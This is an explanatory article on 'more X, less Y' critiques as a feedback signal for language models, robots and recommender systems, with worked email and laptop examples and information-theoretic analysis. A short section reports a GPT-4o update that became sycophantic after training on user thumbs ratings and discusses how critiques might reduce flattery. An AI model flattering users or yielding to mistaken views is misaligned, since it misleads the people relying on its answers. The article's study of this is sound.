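# Directional critiques ("more X, less Y") as a training and steering signal for generative models

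## What is a directional critique?

A directional critique is feedback that names an attribute and the direction in which it should change, such as "more formal", "less violent" or "cheaper". It differs from scoring something or choosing between two versions of it. The practice comes from recommender systems, and *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (Medlar, Liu et al., 2021) names FindMe as the first to use it. People browsed FindMe's catalogue by criticising examples it had already retrieved. Researchers have since tried critiques in image search, design and robotics, and people now type them to generative models every day.

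Suppose a tenant asks a chat assistant for an email to a landlord and gets this draft:

> Hi Tom, hope all is good with you! Just a quick one about the boiler. It has been playing up again since last week, mostly in the mornings but sometimes in the evening too, and to be honest it is getting a bit annoying. Any chance someone could pop round and take a look at some point? Cheers!

The tenant might answer "3 out of 5". This is an absolute rating, a score for one output on its own. A thumbs up or down is also an absolute rating, with only two levels. The assistant's developer learns that the draft is middling, but not what is wrong with it or whether this tenant ever gives a 5.

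If the assistant shows a second draft beside the first, the tenant might answer "I prefer version B". This is a pairwise comparison, in which the tenant picks the better of two outputs without giving a reason. B may be much better or only slightly better, and both drafts may be bad. The tenant may have chosen B for its tone, its length or the missing "Cheers!".

Or the tenant might write "more formal and shorter", which is two critiques. These specify what to change and in which direction, but not how far. They also don't show how good the draft was, because the tenant could use the same four words whether they found the email nearly perfect or hopeless.

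### Outputs as points, feedback as evidence

A simple model makes these differences exact. An attribute is a property that an output can have more or less of. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), which is about sorting texts by such properties, distinguishes attributes from preferences. For example, a flight's duration is an attribute, and wanting a short flight is a preference. Scoring an output on each attribute places it at a point in a space with one axis per attribute.

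Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, built such a space for rewriting text, with axes for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each scaled from 0 to 1. A fixed formula computes every value; length is a word count, and the formality score depends on the mix of parts of speech. Many attributes have no agreed formula. *Let Me Clarify* uses the term "soft attributes" for subjective ones such as clarity, by which two readers may rank the same texts differently. Formality in the ordinary sense is probably softer than a count of nouns and pronouns suggests.

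The model can represent the user in one of two ways. In the target version, the tenant has a point in mind. For example, the draft might have formality 0.3 and length 0.7, while the tenant's ideal email has formality 0.7 and length 0.4. Chang and colleagues remark that requests like this one, for "more formal but shorter", are rare, while requests for "more formal and longer" are frequent. The assistant's rewrite is a third point, and it can miss the target in two ways. Miscalibration is going too far or not far enough in the direction the tenant asked for. A side effect is a change nobody wanted, such as more obscure vocabulary.

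In the weights version, the tenant cares about each attribute to some degree but has no ideal point. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the usual form. A user's reward, the number that represents how good an output is to that user, is a weighted sum of scores for styles such as conciseness and formality. With a fixed positive weight on formality, a more formal email is always better, whereas with a target, an email can become too formal. Medlar and colleagues assume an ideal point. Their example is the speed of a video game character, which is tedious when too slow and hard to control when too fast.

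Either way the system cannot see the target or the weights, and feedback is evidence about them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this in general form: a person who gives feedback chooses, roughly rationally, from a set of options, and each choice is an observation about the reward. The three reactions to the email then have these definitions in the target version:

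- An absolute rating is evidence about the distance between one output and the target. If the tenant scores by distance alone, a 3 fits every target on a circle around the draft.
- A pairwise comparison is evidence that the target lies nearer to one output than to the other. It rules out the half of the space on the loser's side.
- A directional critique is evidence that the target lies above or below the output on a named attribute. "More formal and shorter" leaves the region with formality above 0.3 and length below 0.7.

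A comparison can mislead a learner. Suppose version B has formality 0.7 and length 0.8. The first draft is 0.5 away from the target and B is 0.4 away, so the tenant prefers B, even though B is longer and the tenant wants a shorter email. A learner that sees only this choice could well conclude that the tenant likes long emails.

A directional critique gives a direction but no amount. Medlar and colleagues use a statistical method to estimate the preferred value from many such critiques. If a player finds the character "too slow" at speed x, the best speed for that player lies between x and infinity. A regression can estimate the best speed from many of these half-open intervals, collected at randomly chosen speeds. They first tested the idea on a jar of 568 jelly beans. Each of 60 conference guests heard a random number and said whether the jar held more or fewer beans. The method's estimate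 was 455, and the same guests' free guesses averaged 466, so the directional answers did about as well as direct ones, though both were well short of the truth. Of the 60 guests, 47 found the directional question less demanding. Unlike the number of beans in a jar, a taste in emails may have no right answer.

The attributes a user leaves out are harder to interpret. The tenant did not mention warmth, perhaps because it was already right, because it mattered less than length, or because the tenant never thought about it. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that a system may guess wrongly when it has to infer which options a person was choosing from. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a robotics paper, offers one possible assumption. In the study, people and simulated people watched one movement of a robot arm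 and suggested an improvement in a single aspect, such as "move farther from the stove". The simulated user multiplies the weight of each attribute by the gap still to close, and is most likely to mention the attribute with the largest product. If the tenant's weights are 1 on formality and −2 on length, the products are 0.4 and 0.6, so the tenant would probably ask for "shorter" first.

### Edits, reviews and other neighbours

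The tenant could also rewrite the email. In an edit, which roboticists call a correction, the user supplies the changed output. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) represents a correction as the original plus a difference, which together give a complete new output. An edit therefore specifies both the direction and the size of the change on every attribute at once, including those the tenant altered without caring about them. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classes edits as a special case of pairwise comparison, because the user is known to prefer the edited text to the original. The drawback is that the tenant has to do the writing they wanted the assistant to do.

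A directional critique is feedback that an output should have more or less of something. "Too chatty" is one, whether it stands alone or appears in a long review. Free-form reviews can also contain useful feedback of other kinds. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives the example of a reader who marks a model's humorous story about two people in a particular profession as inappropriate. From the mark alone, a learner cannot tell whether the fault lies in the humour, in humour about professions or in the use of individuals. The reader can make this clear by adding that jokes should not target specific professions, but that remark is a rule rather than a call for more or less of something, so it is not a directional critique. "You forgot the address" is not one either.

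Ordinary complaints often don't take the form "more X, less Y". In *It doesn't look good for a date* (2021), a study of restaurant recommendation, "It looks too casual" means the user wants a fancier place, and "It has a freaking band!" means the user wants a quieter one. In the second complaint, the user names neither an attribute nor a direction, so the system has to infer both from common sense before it can use the complaint as a critique.

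A critique also needs something to react to. "More formal" makes sense only when there is already a draft, whereas "write a formal email" can be followed without one. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) treats this as an advantage, because people volunteer their preferences when they see concrete examples and don't have to fill in a questionnaire beforehand.

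The field uses the word "critique" inconsistently. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it covers labelling behaviour as good or bad, which is a rating. Jiang and colleagues use "critique texts" for written reviews.

### How developers train language models on feedback

When the tenant types "more formal and shorter" and the assistant rewrites one email, the tenant is steering the model. The model's parameters stay the same, and unless the product stores the remark, tomorrow's email will start with "Hi Tom" again. Training uses feedback to change the model itself, which affects every later answer. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of remark for both. In simulation, they first steered a robot arm through 15 rounds of critiques. Its movements improved but did not reach the best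 possible ones, because the method did not use critiques from earlier rounds and the arm could cycle between several good movements. They then used the whole history of critiques to learn what the user wanted in general. Success at steering is therefore weak evidence about training, since an assistant may shorten one email correctly while its developer still doesn't know whether the tenant wants all emails short or just that one.

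To train language models, developers rely mainly on comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method, known as RLHF. The developer starts with a model that can already follow requests. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model is usually a second language model with a small added part that turns a request and an answer into a single number. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers also fine-tune models on example answers and reward them on tasks where a program can check the result.

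The Bradley-Terry model connects people's choices to the reward model's numbers. If the two emails have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probability. The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two emails equally and 0.13 if it scores the chosen email 2 points higher.

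The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for why a person preferred one response. Some interfaces ask people to rate how much better the winner is on an eight-step scale, but Lambert reports that developers still reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. An ordinary reward model also gives a response the same score for every reader. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a personalized variant in which all users share a set of reward directions and differ only in their weights. This variant applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each user's scores.

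Developers can turn ratings into artificial comparisons by collecting scores from 1 to 5 and pairing the best-rated answer to a request with a worse-rated one. Thumbs up and thumbs down can also feed directly into the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added a signal based on these ratings from users to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

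### The two claims

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users when they need correction or qualification. It includes giving in to a mistaken opinion and overpraising someone's work, which *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats as separable behaviours.

Researchers still disagree about where sycophancy begins, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) acknowledges, but the disagreement hardly affects the email example. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions: the user signals a belief, preference or self-image, the model shifts towards it, and the answer becomes less truthful, independent or complete as a result. A change of style alone does not meet these conditions, so an assistant that follows the critique "more formal" is not being sycophantic.

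Advocates of directional critiques can claim that critiques reveal what users want more reliably than ratings and pairwise comparisons do, because the user names the quality that matters instead of combining tone, length and everything else into one verdict. Yang and colleagues come close to this claim when they call comparative language "considerably more informative than preference comparisons". But an informative critique can still be unreliable, since a user may ask for "more formal" and dislike the result, or mean something by "formal" that the system does not.

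The other claim is that directional critiques encourage less flattery than thumbs ratings. People may give a thumbs up to whatever pleased them, so a model trained on those ratings can learn to flatter. A critique such as "shorter" describes a change to the text and doesn't record whether the answer pleased the user. But users choose which attributes to name, so they can still ask for flattery. For example, a tenant who shows the assistant a weak legal case can ask it to be "more positive about my chances".

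## How much can one critique tell a learner?

The direction in a critique gives a learner no more information than a pairwise comparison. Knowing that "more formal" would help rules out half of the tastes a user might have, and an error-free comparison also rules out half at best. The user's choice of attribute can add information. For example, a user who could have criticized any of eight attributes and chose formality has probably revealed that formality matters most.

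### Counting the possibilities

Such gains are usually measured in bits. A message carries one bit if it halves the possibilities, two bits if it leaves a quarter of them, and so on. Here the possibilities are the weights that a user might put on each attribute. If formality and length are the only attributes of the email to the landlord, the tenant's weights can be plotted as a point, with formality on the horizontal axis and length on the vertical. Doubling both weights changes none of the tenant's choices, so only the point's direction from the origin matters. If the learner starts with no idea of the tenant's taste, all 360 degrees are equally likely.

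The tenant prefers version B, which is 0.4 more formal and 0.1 longer than the first draft. In this model that means

0.4 × w_formality + 0.1 × w_length > 0.

The boundary, where the sum is zero, is a straight line through the origin. The tenant's weights lie on one side of it, so 180 degrees remain. Jeon and colleagues point out that, for any number of attributes, a comparison cuts the space of possible rewards in half along a flat boundary if the reward is a weighted sum.

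"More formal", taken as a bare direction, means that w_formality > 0. The boundary is now the vertical axis, and again 180 degrees remain. The critique and the comparison each carry one bit, but the critique is easier to interpret because it concerns only formality, while the comparison mixes formality with length. Either may carry less later in the conversation, since a learner that already predicts that the tenant likes formality gains little from a repeat of the critique.

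Suppose the tenant always names the attribute with the largest weight, positive or negative. "More formal" then means that w_formality is positive and larger in size than w_length. Only bearings within 45 degrees of the positive formality axis meet both conditions. They make up a quarter of the circle, so the critique provides two bits of information, as much as two well-chosen comparisons.

With d attributes there are 2d possible critiques, since each attribute can go up or down. If all of them are equally likely, one critique carries log₂(2d) = 1 + log₂(d) bits, where the 1 comes from the direction and the log₂(d) from the choice of attribute.

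| Feedback | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 bit |
| Five-point rating | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| One critique, two attributes | 4 | 2 bits |
| One critique, eight attributes | 16 | 4 bits |

The rating's bits narrow down how good the draft is, while the critique's bits narrow down what the tenant cares about.

Users also react to the draft in front of them, so they won't always name the attribute they care about most. In the robot-arm study described earlier, the simulated user was most likely to mention the attribute with the largest product of weight and remaining gap. Suppose a draft has six times as much room for improvement in length as in formality. Under that rule, even a tenant who cares far more about formality may ask for "shorter". Because this request is more predictable, it reveals less about the tenant. It leaves 45% of the bearings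 instead of 25%, and carries about 1.2 bits.

### Why real feedback carries less

The figures in the table are upper limits, reached only if users give every possible answer equally often and make no mistakes. If half of all critiques were "shorter" and the other fifteen options were equally common, the average information per critique would fall from 4 bits to just under 3.

Mistakes remove a larger share of the information from a comparison than from a critique. A tenant who picks the wrong email one time in four conveys only 0.19 bits per comparison. A tenant who gives the wrong critique one time in four, choosing at random among the other fifteen, still conveys 2.2 bits. Even at one time in two, the critique would carry about 1 bit, as much as a perfect comparison. This calculation favors critiques, though, because choosing correctly among sixteen options is harder than choosing between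 two, and real mistakes are unlikely to be random. People who find an email dull may regularly call it too long, and a learner that treats such errors as random will draw the wrong conclusion.

*How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) uses data in which people rated the same items twice to estimate how much one rating reveals about a person's preference. The information the two ratings share is a lower limit on this amount, provided that preferences stayed the same and people did not rely on memory of their first rating when giving the second. The shared information was 0.42 bits on a two-point scale, 0.83 on a six-point scale and 0.81 on a ten-point scale. These scales can carry at most 1, 2.6 and 3.3 bits, so most of their capacity may be lost, and going from six points to ten did not increase the estimate.

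Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are quicker to give than finer ones, but Kluver and colleagues estimated that a ten-point scale yields more information per second, 0.19 bits against 0.11. A typed critique presumably takes longer than either, so it needs to carry several times as much information to be worth the effort. Researchers could apply the same method to critiques by asking people to critique the same draft twice, some weeks apart, and counting how often they name the same attribute in the same direction.

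### Reading the choice of attribute

When feedback is a choice among options, a listener can also learn from the options the person passed over. This is why a listener can infer that formality matters from the fact that the user mentioned it. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

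Their formula for such choices applies directly to critiques. Let r(c) be the reward of the output that would result from carrying out critique c. The probability that the user gives this critique is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the critiques the user might have given, and β measures how reliably the user picks the best one. Suppose that "more formal" would improve the email by 2 units, "shorter" by 1, and the two opposite requests by nothing. With β = 1, the tenant asks for "more formal" 61% of the time, "shorter" 22% of the time and each of the others 8% of the time. With β = 0 the choice is random and reveals nothing. The learner works backwards with Bayes' rule, giving more credence to those weights that make the observed critique likely.

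In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) tested the principle on driving styles. They showed people two ways for a simulated car to drive through the same scene and asked which was better. In a second condition, they also asked which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for the preference. They modeled people as tending to name the feature whose weight, multiplied by how much that feature differed between the two drives, was largest. Ten students answered 20 questions of each kind and then compared the resulting driving styles in ten new scenes. They chose the style learned with the feature questions 74% of the time.

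The result supports asking for a reason, but each richer question required two answers, so the study does not show that naming a feature gives the learner more information than a second comparison would. In simulations with noisy users, learning improved when users could answer "I don't know" to the feature question. This suggests that an interface should not make people name an attribute when they have none in mind.

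When feedback does not name an attribute, the learner has to guess which one the person meant. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) addresses this problem for people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. Someone who pushes a cup of coffee closer to the table may also tilt it by accident, and a simple learner would conclude that the person wants tilted cups. The paper's method instead assumes that each push is meant to change a single feature. It picks the feature that best explains the push and ignores the other changes. A spoken critique removes the need to guess because the user names the attribute. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) goes further by building the inference from what people mention into the reward model's loss, the penalty that training minimises, for a robot.

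### Learning from directions alone

Bare directions can be enough to learn a user's priorities if the learner collects them well. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020), Jin, Murphey and colleagues designed an algorithm for robots that uses only the half-space argument and draws no conclusion about priorities from the user's choice. Their robot plans its movements by minimising a cost, a weighted sum of features such as position and effort. The features are programmed in, but the algorithm has to learn the user's weights. Each round of learning has four steps.

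1. **Plan.** The robot takes a guess at the weights from the region that is still possible and carries out the best movement for that guess.
2. **Correct.** The user watches and presses a key, such as "up", at some point during the movement. The algorithm ignores the strength of the correction. It assumes only that a small push in this direction would lower the user's true cost, which means that the push lies within 90 degrees of the direction in which the cost falls fastest. Half of all possible pushes qualify.
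3. **Cut.** Because the cost is a weighted sum, this assumption becomes a linear inequality, h·θ + b < 0, where θ is the list of the user's weights. The robot can compute h and b from the push and its own planned movement. It then discards all weights that violate the inequality. The boundary always passes through the current guess, because the planned movement was already the best one for that guess and no small push would have improved it.
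4. **Guess again.** The next guess is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. The robot cannot control the angle of the next cut, but the cut will pass through its guess. From a guess near the edge, a cut might remove only a sliver. From this centre, every possible cut removes a substantial share.

With r weights, each correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, so at most (1 − 1/r)^k of it is left after k corrections. For four weights, each correction is guaranteed to remove at least a quarter of the volume, which amounts to 0.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect halving. In a simulated pendulum task, the four weights could each lie between 0 and 5, and the aim was to shrink the region to the volume of a box 0.2 wide on each side. The formula guarantees this within 55 corrections. The bound rises quickly with the number of weights, reaching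 235 corrections for eight. These are worst-case figures. In the pendulum simulations, the weights settled after about 20 corrections and the movement after about 10.

Most earlier methods used the size of a correction as well as its direction, and Jin and colleagues argue that this makes correcting harder. If size counts, each correction has to leave the robot's movement better than before. As the movement approaches the ideal, the range of corrections that improve it shrinks, and people overshoot. Half of all directions remain acceptable throughout if the method uses only direction.

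Seventeen volunteers from an engineering college, 16 of them men, tested this by playing two computer games. In one game they taught a robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and in the other they taught a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) to fly through a gate and land. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Each volunteer played five rounds of each game with the directional method and five with an earlier method, which used the length of a key press as the size of the correction. A round failed after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the quadrotor game.

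| | Directions only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: rounds won | 98% | 80% |
| Robot arm: corrections per win | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Quadrotor: rounds won | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per win | 3.3 | 12.2 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and ten of the 17 volunteers said that the robot seemed much smarter with the directional method. The large gap in corrections has more than one possible cause, because the two methods also update their weights differently and the length of a key press is a crude way to express size. The games therefore show that the directional algorithm works better than the other one, but they are weaker evidence that people give directions more reliably than amounts. Three or four corrections also couldn't determine all five weights in the arm game or all seven in the quadrotor game, but they didn't need to, since a player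 won as soon as the robot completed the task.

The researchers also tried the method on a small real quadrotor with one novice user, who had practised on the game. On the first flight, the drone passed to the right of the gate, and the user corrected it sideways. On the second, it flew too low, and the user pressed "up". On the third, it came close to the left pillar and made an emergency stop, but the user had already pressed a key to steer it away, and that correction still counted. On the fourth, it flew through the gate and landed on the target.

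This setting is easier than writing emails because the robot has equations that describe how a push changes its movement and thus every feature in its cost function, whereas nobody has equations for how "more formal" changes a text. But each cut is final, so a single wrong correction can remove the user's true weights from the region. Jin and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging several corrections before each cut, so that only the average has to point the right way. A learner that uses Bayes' rule can recover from a wrong correction more easily, because it lowers the odds of some weights without deleting them.

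### Theory of richer feedback

Jin and colleagues' guarantee depends on the number of attributes, but naming the relevant attribute can remove that dependence, at least in sorting tasks. In a form of teaching called discriminative feature feedback, the learner sorts a new case into a category and shows an earlier case as its reason. If the category is wrong, the teacher names a feature that separates the two cases. For example, a learner might call a bat a bird because it resembles a sparrow, and the teacher would reply that the bat has fur. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) proves a limit on the number of mistakes that holds however many features exist, even with an imperfect teacher. The original protocol assumed that the teacher's features neatly divide whole groups of cases. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) extends the theory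 to teachers who follow other rules. These features are either present or absent, so the results support naming an attribute but do not cover saying whether it should increase or decrease.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of feedback on one task. A learner has to find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options at each step. If it learns only whether the whole solution is right, the difficulty grows as S to the power L. If it learns where the first mistake is, the difficulty grows as S times L. If it also learns the correct step, the difficulty grows as L. With three steps and ten options each, these come to 1,000, 30 and 3.

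A directional critique would fall between the last two. For example, suppose an email has three attributes, each with ten possible levels, and the user names one wrong attribute per draft and says whether it should go up or down. If the assistant always tries a middle level from those still possible, each critique rules out about half of them for that attribute, so it needs at most nine critiques to get all three right. This assumes that the assistant can set each attribute exactly and without side effects.

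Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from language is no harder than learning from scores if the feedback distinguishes between any two hypotheses that imply different scores. Directional critiques can fail this condition because they don't include a score. But the condition isn't necessary. Feedback that reveals the best answer without its score also makes learning easy, and a series of critiques can lead to the best email without revealing how good any draft was.

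All of this theory assumes feedback that is right on average. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) quantifies the harm from misleading feedback in a system that finds the language model a user likes best, using comparisons and comments in words. It gives an upper limit on regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best model from the start. One unit of informative language lowers this limit by one unit, and one unit of misleading language raises it by at most one. Comments can therefore do as much harm as good, and their value depends on how often users' words match their preferences.

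### What a critique leaves open

Because a critique gives no amount, the learner needs several to find out how far to go. If it always tries the middle of the remaining range, five critiques about formality narrow that range to 1/32 of the scale, but the user has to look at five drafts. Some image search systems use this kind of binary search over attributes.

A critique also leaves the trade-offs vague. A tenant who asks for "more formal" may care slightly more about formality than about length, or a hundred times more, and repeating the request does not show which. Asking the tenant to choose between a formal long email and a casual short one does help, because the choice depends on the ratio of the two weights. Comparisons may therefore be most useful after critiques have established the rough direction. Jeon and colleagues found a similar order when they let a simulated robot choose which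 type of feedback to ask for, with demonstrations best early on and comparisons best later, for fine-tuning. A sequence of critiques can also reveal something about trade-offs if the tenant switches from "more formal" to "shorter" and the learner can estimate how much room for improvement each attribute had left.

A request for a different style doesn't show whether the content is correct. Suppose a tenant's boiler has been failing since last month, but the model's draft email says last week. If the tenant asks only for "more formal", the result is a formal email with the wrong date. A learner that treats the tenant's silence about the date as approval would be worse off than one that received no feedback.

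A critique's silence about an attribute is most misleading when the user never noticed that attribute. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping kept them from noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

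They then simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid containing lava, while the robot held false beliefs about which routes the person had considered. The median loss was zero for every type of false belief, so these errors were often harmless, but some were very harmful. In one case, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, so the robot learned badly wrong weights. In the worst case, the person's best available option is the worst of all the options the robot thinks they considered, and the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

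These experiments used demonstrations, but the same error can occur with critiques. If the tenant noticed only three of the eight attributes, there were six possible critiques, and the one given conveys at most 2.6 bits. A learner designed for sixteen possible critiques will treat it as 4 bits, and the extra 1.4 will be unfounded conclusions about the five attributes the tenant didn't notice.

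## How do recommender systems use "like this, but cheaper"?

A critiquing recommender system shows a shopper an item, uses a critique such as "cheaper" to choose the next one, and repeats this until the shopper finds something worth buying. *Evaluating Compound Critiquing Recommenders* (Reilly, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) describes critiques as a compromise between stating exact values and picking a favourite. Asking for a camera with 512 MB of storage narrows the search a lot, but the shopper has to know how much storage they need. They don't need to know that to pick the better of two cameras, but the system learns less from their choice. Many buyers who don't know how many megapixels to ask for do know that they want a higher resolution, and they can give that as a critique.

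Shoppers may also not know what they want until they see what is on offer. Chen and Pu, in *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems* (2010), start from psychological research by Payne and colleagues, who argue that people construct their preferences while choosing. If so, what a user wants can change during a session. A shopper who asks for "cheaper" and later for "more expensive" may have made a mistake, or may have learned that €700 buys less than they expected.

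### From RABBIT to the 2012 survey

Chen and Pu trace the idea to RABBIT, a 1982 interface that helped people write database queries. The FindMe systems brought it to shopping in the 1990s. One of them, Entrée, recommended restaurants and had buttons for critiques such as "cheaper" and "more formal". Another, Car Navigator, had a "sportier" button, which raised horsepower and acceleration and allowed a higher price. The designers fixed these buttons in advance, so a shopper who had already declined every sporty car would still see the "sportier" button.

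Other systems accepted critiques in conversation. ExpertClerk (2001) showed three contrasting products, explained how they differed and asked for reactions, such as "this one is too dark for me compared with the other two". In their survey *Critiquing-based recommenders* (2012), Chen and Pu divide critiquing systems into those that take critiques in natural language, those that suggest critiques and those that let users compose their own. By then a few websites, such as the film site MovieLens, had begun to try critiquing, but most research systems recommended things like laptops, cameras and flats. Chen explains in *Critiquing-based Recommender Systems and User Experiences* that buyers will put more effort into choosing a computer or house than a song because a bad choice costs far more.

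### Two rounds with seven laptops

Suppose a shop sells these laptops and shows A first.

| Laptop | Price | Weight | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,000 | 2.0 kg | 14 in |
| B | €900 | 2.1 kg | 14.5 in |
| C | €1,050 | 1.9 kg | 15 in |
| D | €800 | 1.7 kg | 15.5 in |
| E | €850 | 1.5 kg | 15 in |
| F | €700 | 2.6 kg | 16 in |
| G | €1,400 | 1.2 kg | 13 in |

A critique of a single attribute is called a unit critique. The simplest systems remove every item that fails the critique and show the remaining item most similar to the last one shown. To measure how different two laptops are, the shop can divide the difference in each attribute by that attribute's full range in the catalogue and add up the results.

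In the first round, the shopper looks at A and asks for "cheaper". B, D, E and F pass the filter. B is the closest to A, at a distance of 0.38, so the shop shows B. In the second round, the shopper asks for "lighter". Of the laptops not yet shown, C, D, E and G weigh less than B, and C is the closest to B, at 0.52. The filter applied only the latest critique, so it let C through even though C costs €1,050, which is more than A, the laptop the shopper first rejected as too expensive.

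Incremental critiquing fixes this by keeping the session's critiques and scoring each item by how well it fits them. A simple score is the share of past critiques that an item satisfies. C satisfies one of the two, while D and E satisfy both. E is closer to B than D is, so the shop shows E, which costs €850 and weighs 1.5 kg.

The score also handles contradictory critiques. Suppose the shopper asks first for less than €850 and later for more than €900. Strict filters would leave nothing to show. With scores, each laptop satisfies at most one of the two requests, and the shopper's other critiques and similarity to the last item determine the order. Reilly, Zhang and colleagues (2007) explain in *A Comparison of Two Compound Critiquing Systems* that the score is meant for this, since shoppers are not always consistent. However, a plain count of satisfied critiques gives old and new ones equal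 weight, which is wrong for a shopper who has changed their mind.

### Mining compound critiques from the catalogue

The shopper could have reached E in one round with the compound critique "cheaper, lighter, larger screen". *Dynamic Critiquing* (Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues, 2004) proposed generating new compound critiques in each round from the items still available.

The system first describes every other laptop by how it differs from A. B becomes "cheaper, heavier, larger screen", and both D and E become "cheaper, lighter, larger screen". The system then looks for recurring combinations with Apriori, an algorithm retailers use to find products that customers often buy together. Apriori starts with single differences and builds up to longer combinations. It drops any combination that is too rare, because adding another difference cannot make it more common.

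A combination's support is the share of items that fit it. "Cheaper, larger screen" fits four of the six other laptops, a support of 67%. "Cheaper, lighter, larger screen" fits two, a support of 33%. If the shopper clicks on the second combination, only D and E remain, and the shop shows E because it is closer to A.

Even a small catalogue yields too many combinations to show. With 120 PCs, Reilly and colleagues' system found more than 200 in the first round but could show only five. Critiques with high support are more likely to suit the shopper than those with low support, but they remove fewer items. The researchers tried selecting critiques each way, and low support worked better, as described below.

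Shoppers can also learn about the catalogue from compound critiques. "Faster, more memory, more expensive", for example, shows them that faster laptops cost more. A shopper using unit critiques might press "cheaper" several times, discover that the laptops have become too slow, and have to go back. A generative model has no catalogue to mine, but it could write several drafts of an email and mine the differences between them in the same way.

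### Building critiques from a utility function

Mining finds out what the shop has, without asking whether the shopper would like it. Zhang and Pu's alternative begins with an estimate of the shopper's taste, in the form of a weighted sum like the one used earlier for emails:

U(laptop) = Σ wᵢ Vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the laptop's value on attribute i, such as its price. Vᵢ turns that value into a score, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. All weights start equal.

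Suppose that each V runs from 0 for the worst laptop in the catalogue to 1 for the best, and that the shopper likes low prices, low weight and large screens. If the three attributes count equally, D scores 0.78, E 0.75, F 0.67 and A 0.44. The system takes the five highest-scoring items and turns each into a critique by comparing it with A. D becomes "cheaper, lighter, larger screen", and F becomes "cheaper, larger screen, but heavier". If the laptop's weight counted for half of the score and the other two attributes for a quarter each, E would score higher than D, 0.76 to 0.74.

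When the shopper clicks on one of these critiques, the item behind it becomes the new reference. The system takes that item's values as the shopper's preferred values and adjusts each weight according to how far the preferred value moved. One click therefore changes the estimate for every attribute. If a shopper picks D for its price, the system also records a preference for a 15.5-inch screen, a drawback that edits share.

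Chen and Pu combined the two methods. Their system mines combinations from the catalogue, but ranks them by the shopper's estimated taste instead of by support. The rank depends on a weighted sum, in which each improvement counts 0.75 and each sacrifice 0.25, multiplied by the average utility of the items that fit. In the laptop example, "cheaper, lighter, larger screen" and "cheaper, heavier, larger screen" each fit two laptops, so they have equal support. The formula gives the first 0.57 and the second 0.35. Another factor lowers the rank of critiques that resemble those already chosen, so the shopper sees a varied list.

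The researchers tested 13 paper prototypes before settling on an interface. People preferred full phrases, such as "a lower price and faster processor speed, but heavier weight", to strings of adjectives, and many found trade-offs among more than three attributes hard to follow.

A later family of systems reuses other shoppers' critiques. Contreras and Salamó, in *Data-driven decision making in Critique-based Recommenders*, describe one that searches past sessions for people who gave the same critiques of the same products. It then recommends what those people finally chose, based on both the degree of overlap and the product's average rating. If no past session overlaps, the system falls back on incremental critiquing. It uses a critique as evidence of which earlier shoppers the current one resembles, as well as of the price or weight the shopper wants.

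### What simulated shoppers can show

Reilly and colleagues tested their mined critiques on simulated shoppers. They removed one PC at a time from the catalogue of 120 and treated it as the shopper's ideal. The target was the most similar PC left. The simulated shopper started with a query giving one, three or five features of the ideal PC, then chose critiques until the system showed the target.

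With unit critiques alone, the average session took 5.89 rounds. Adding five compound critiques with high support lowered the average only slightly, to 5.68, while adding five with low support lowered it to 3.8, a reduction of about 36%. The reduction was largest, at about 40%, for shoppers who began with only one feature, which fits the idea that critiques help most when the initial request is vague.

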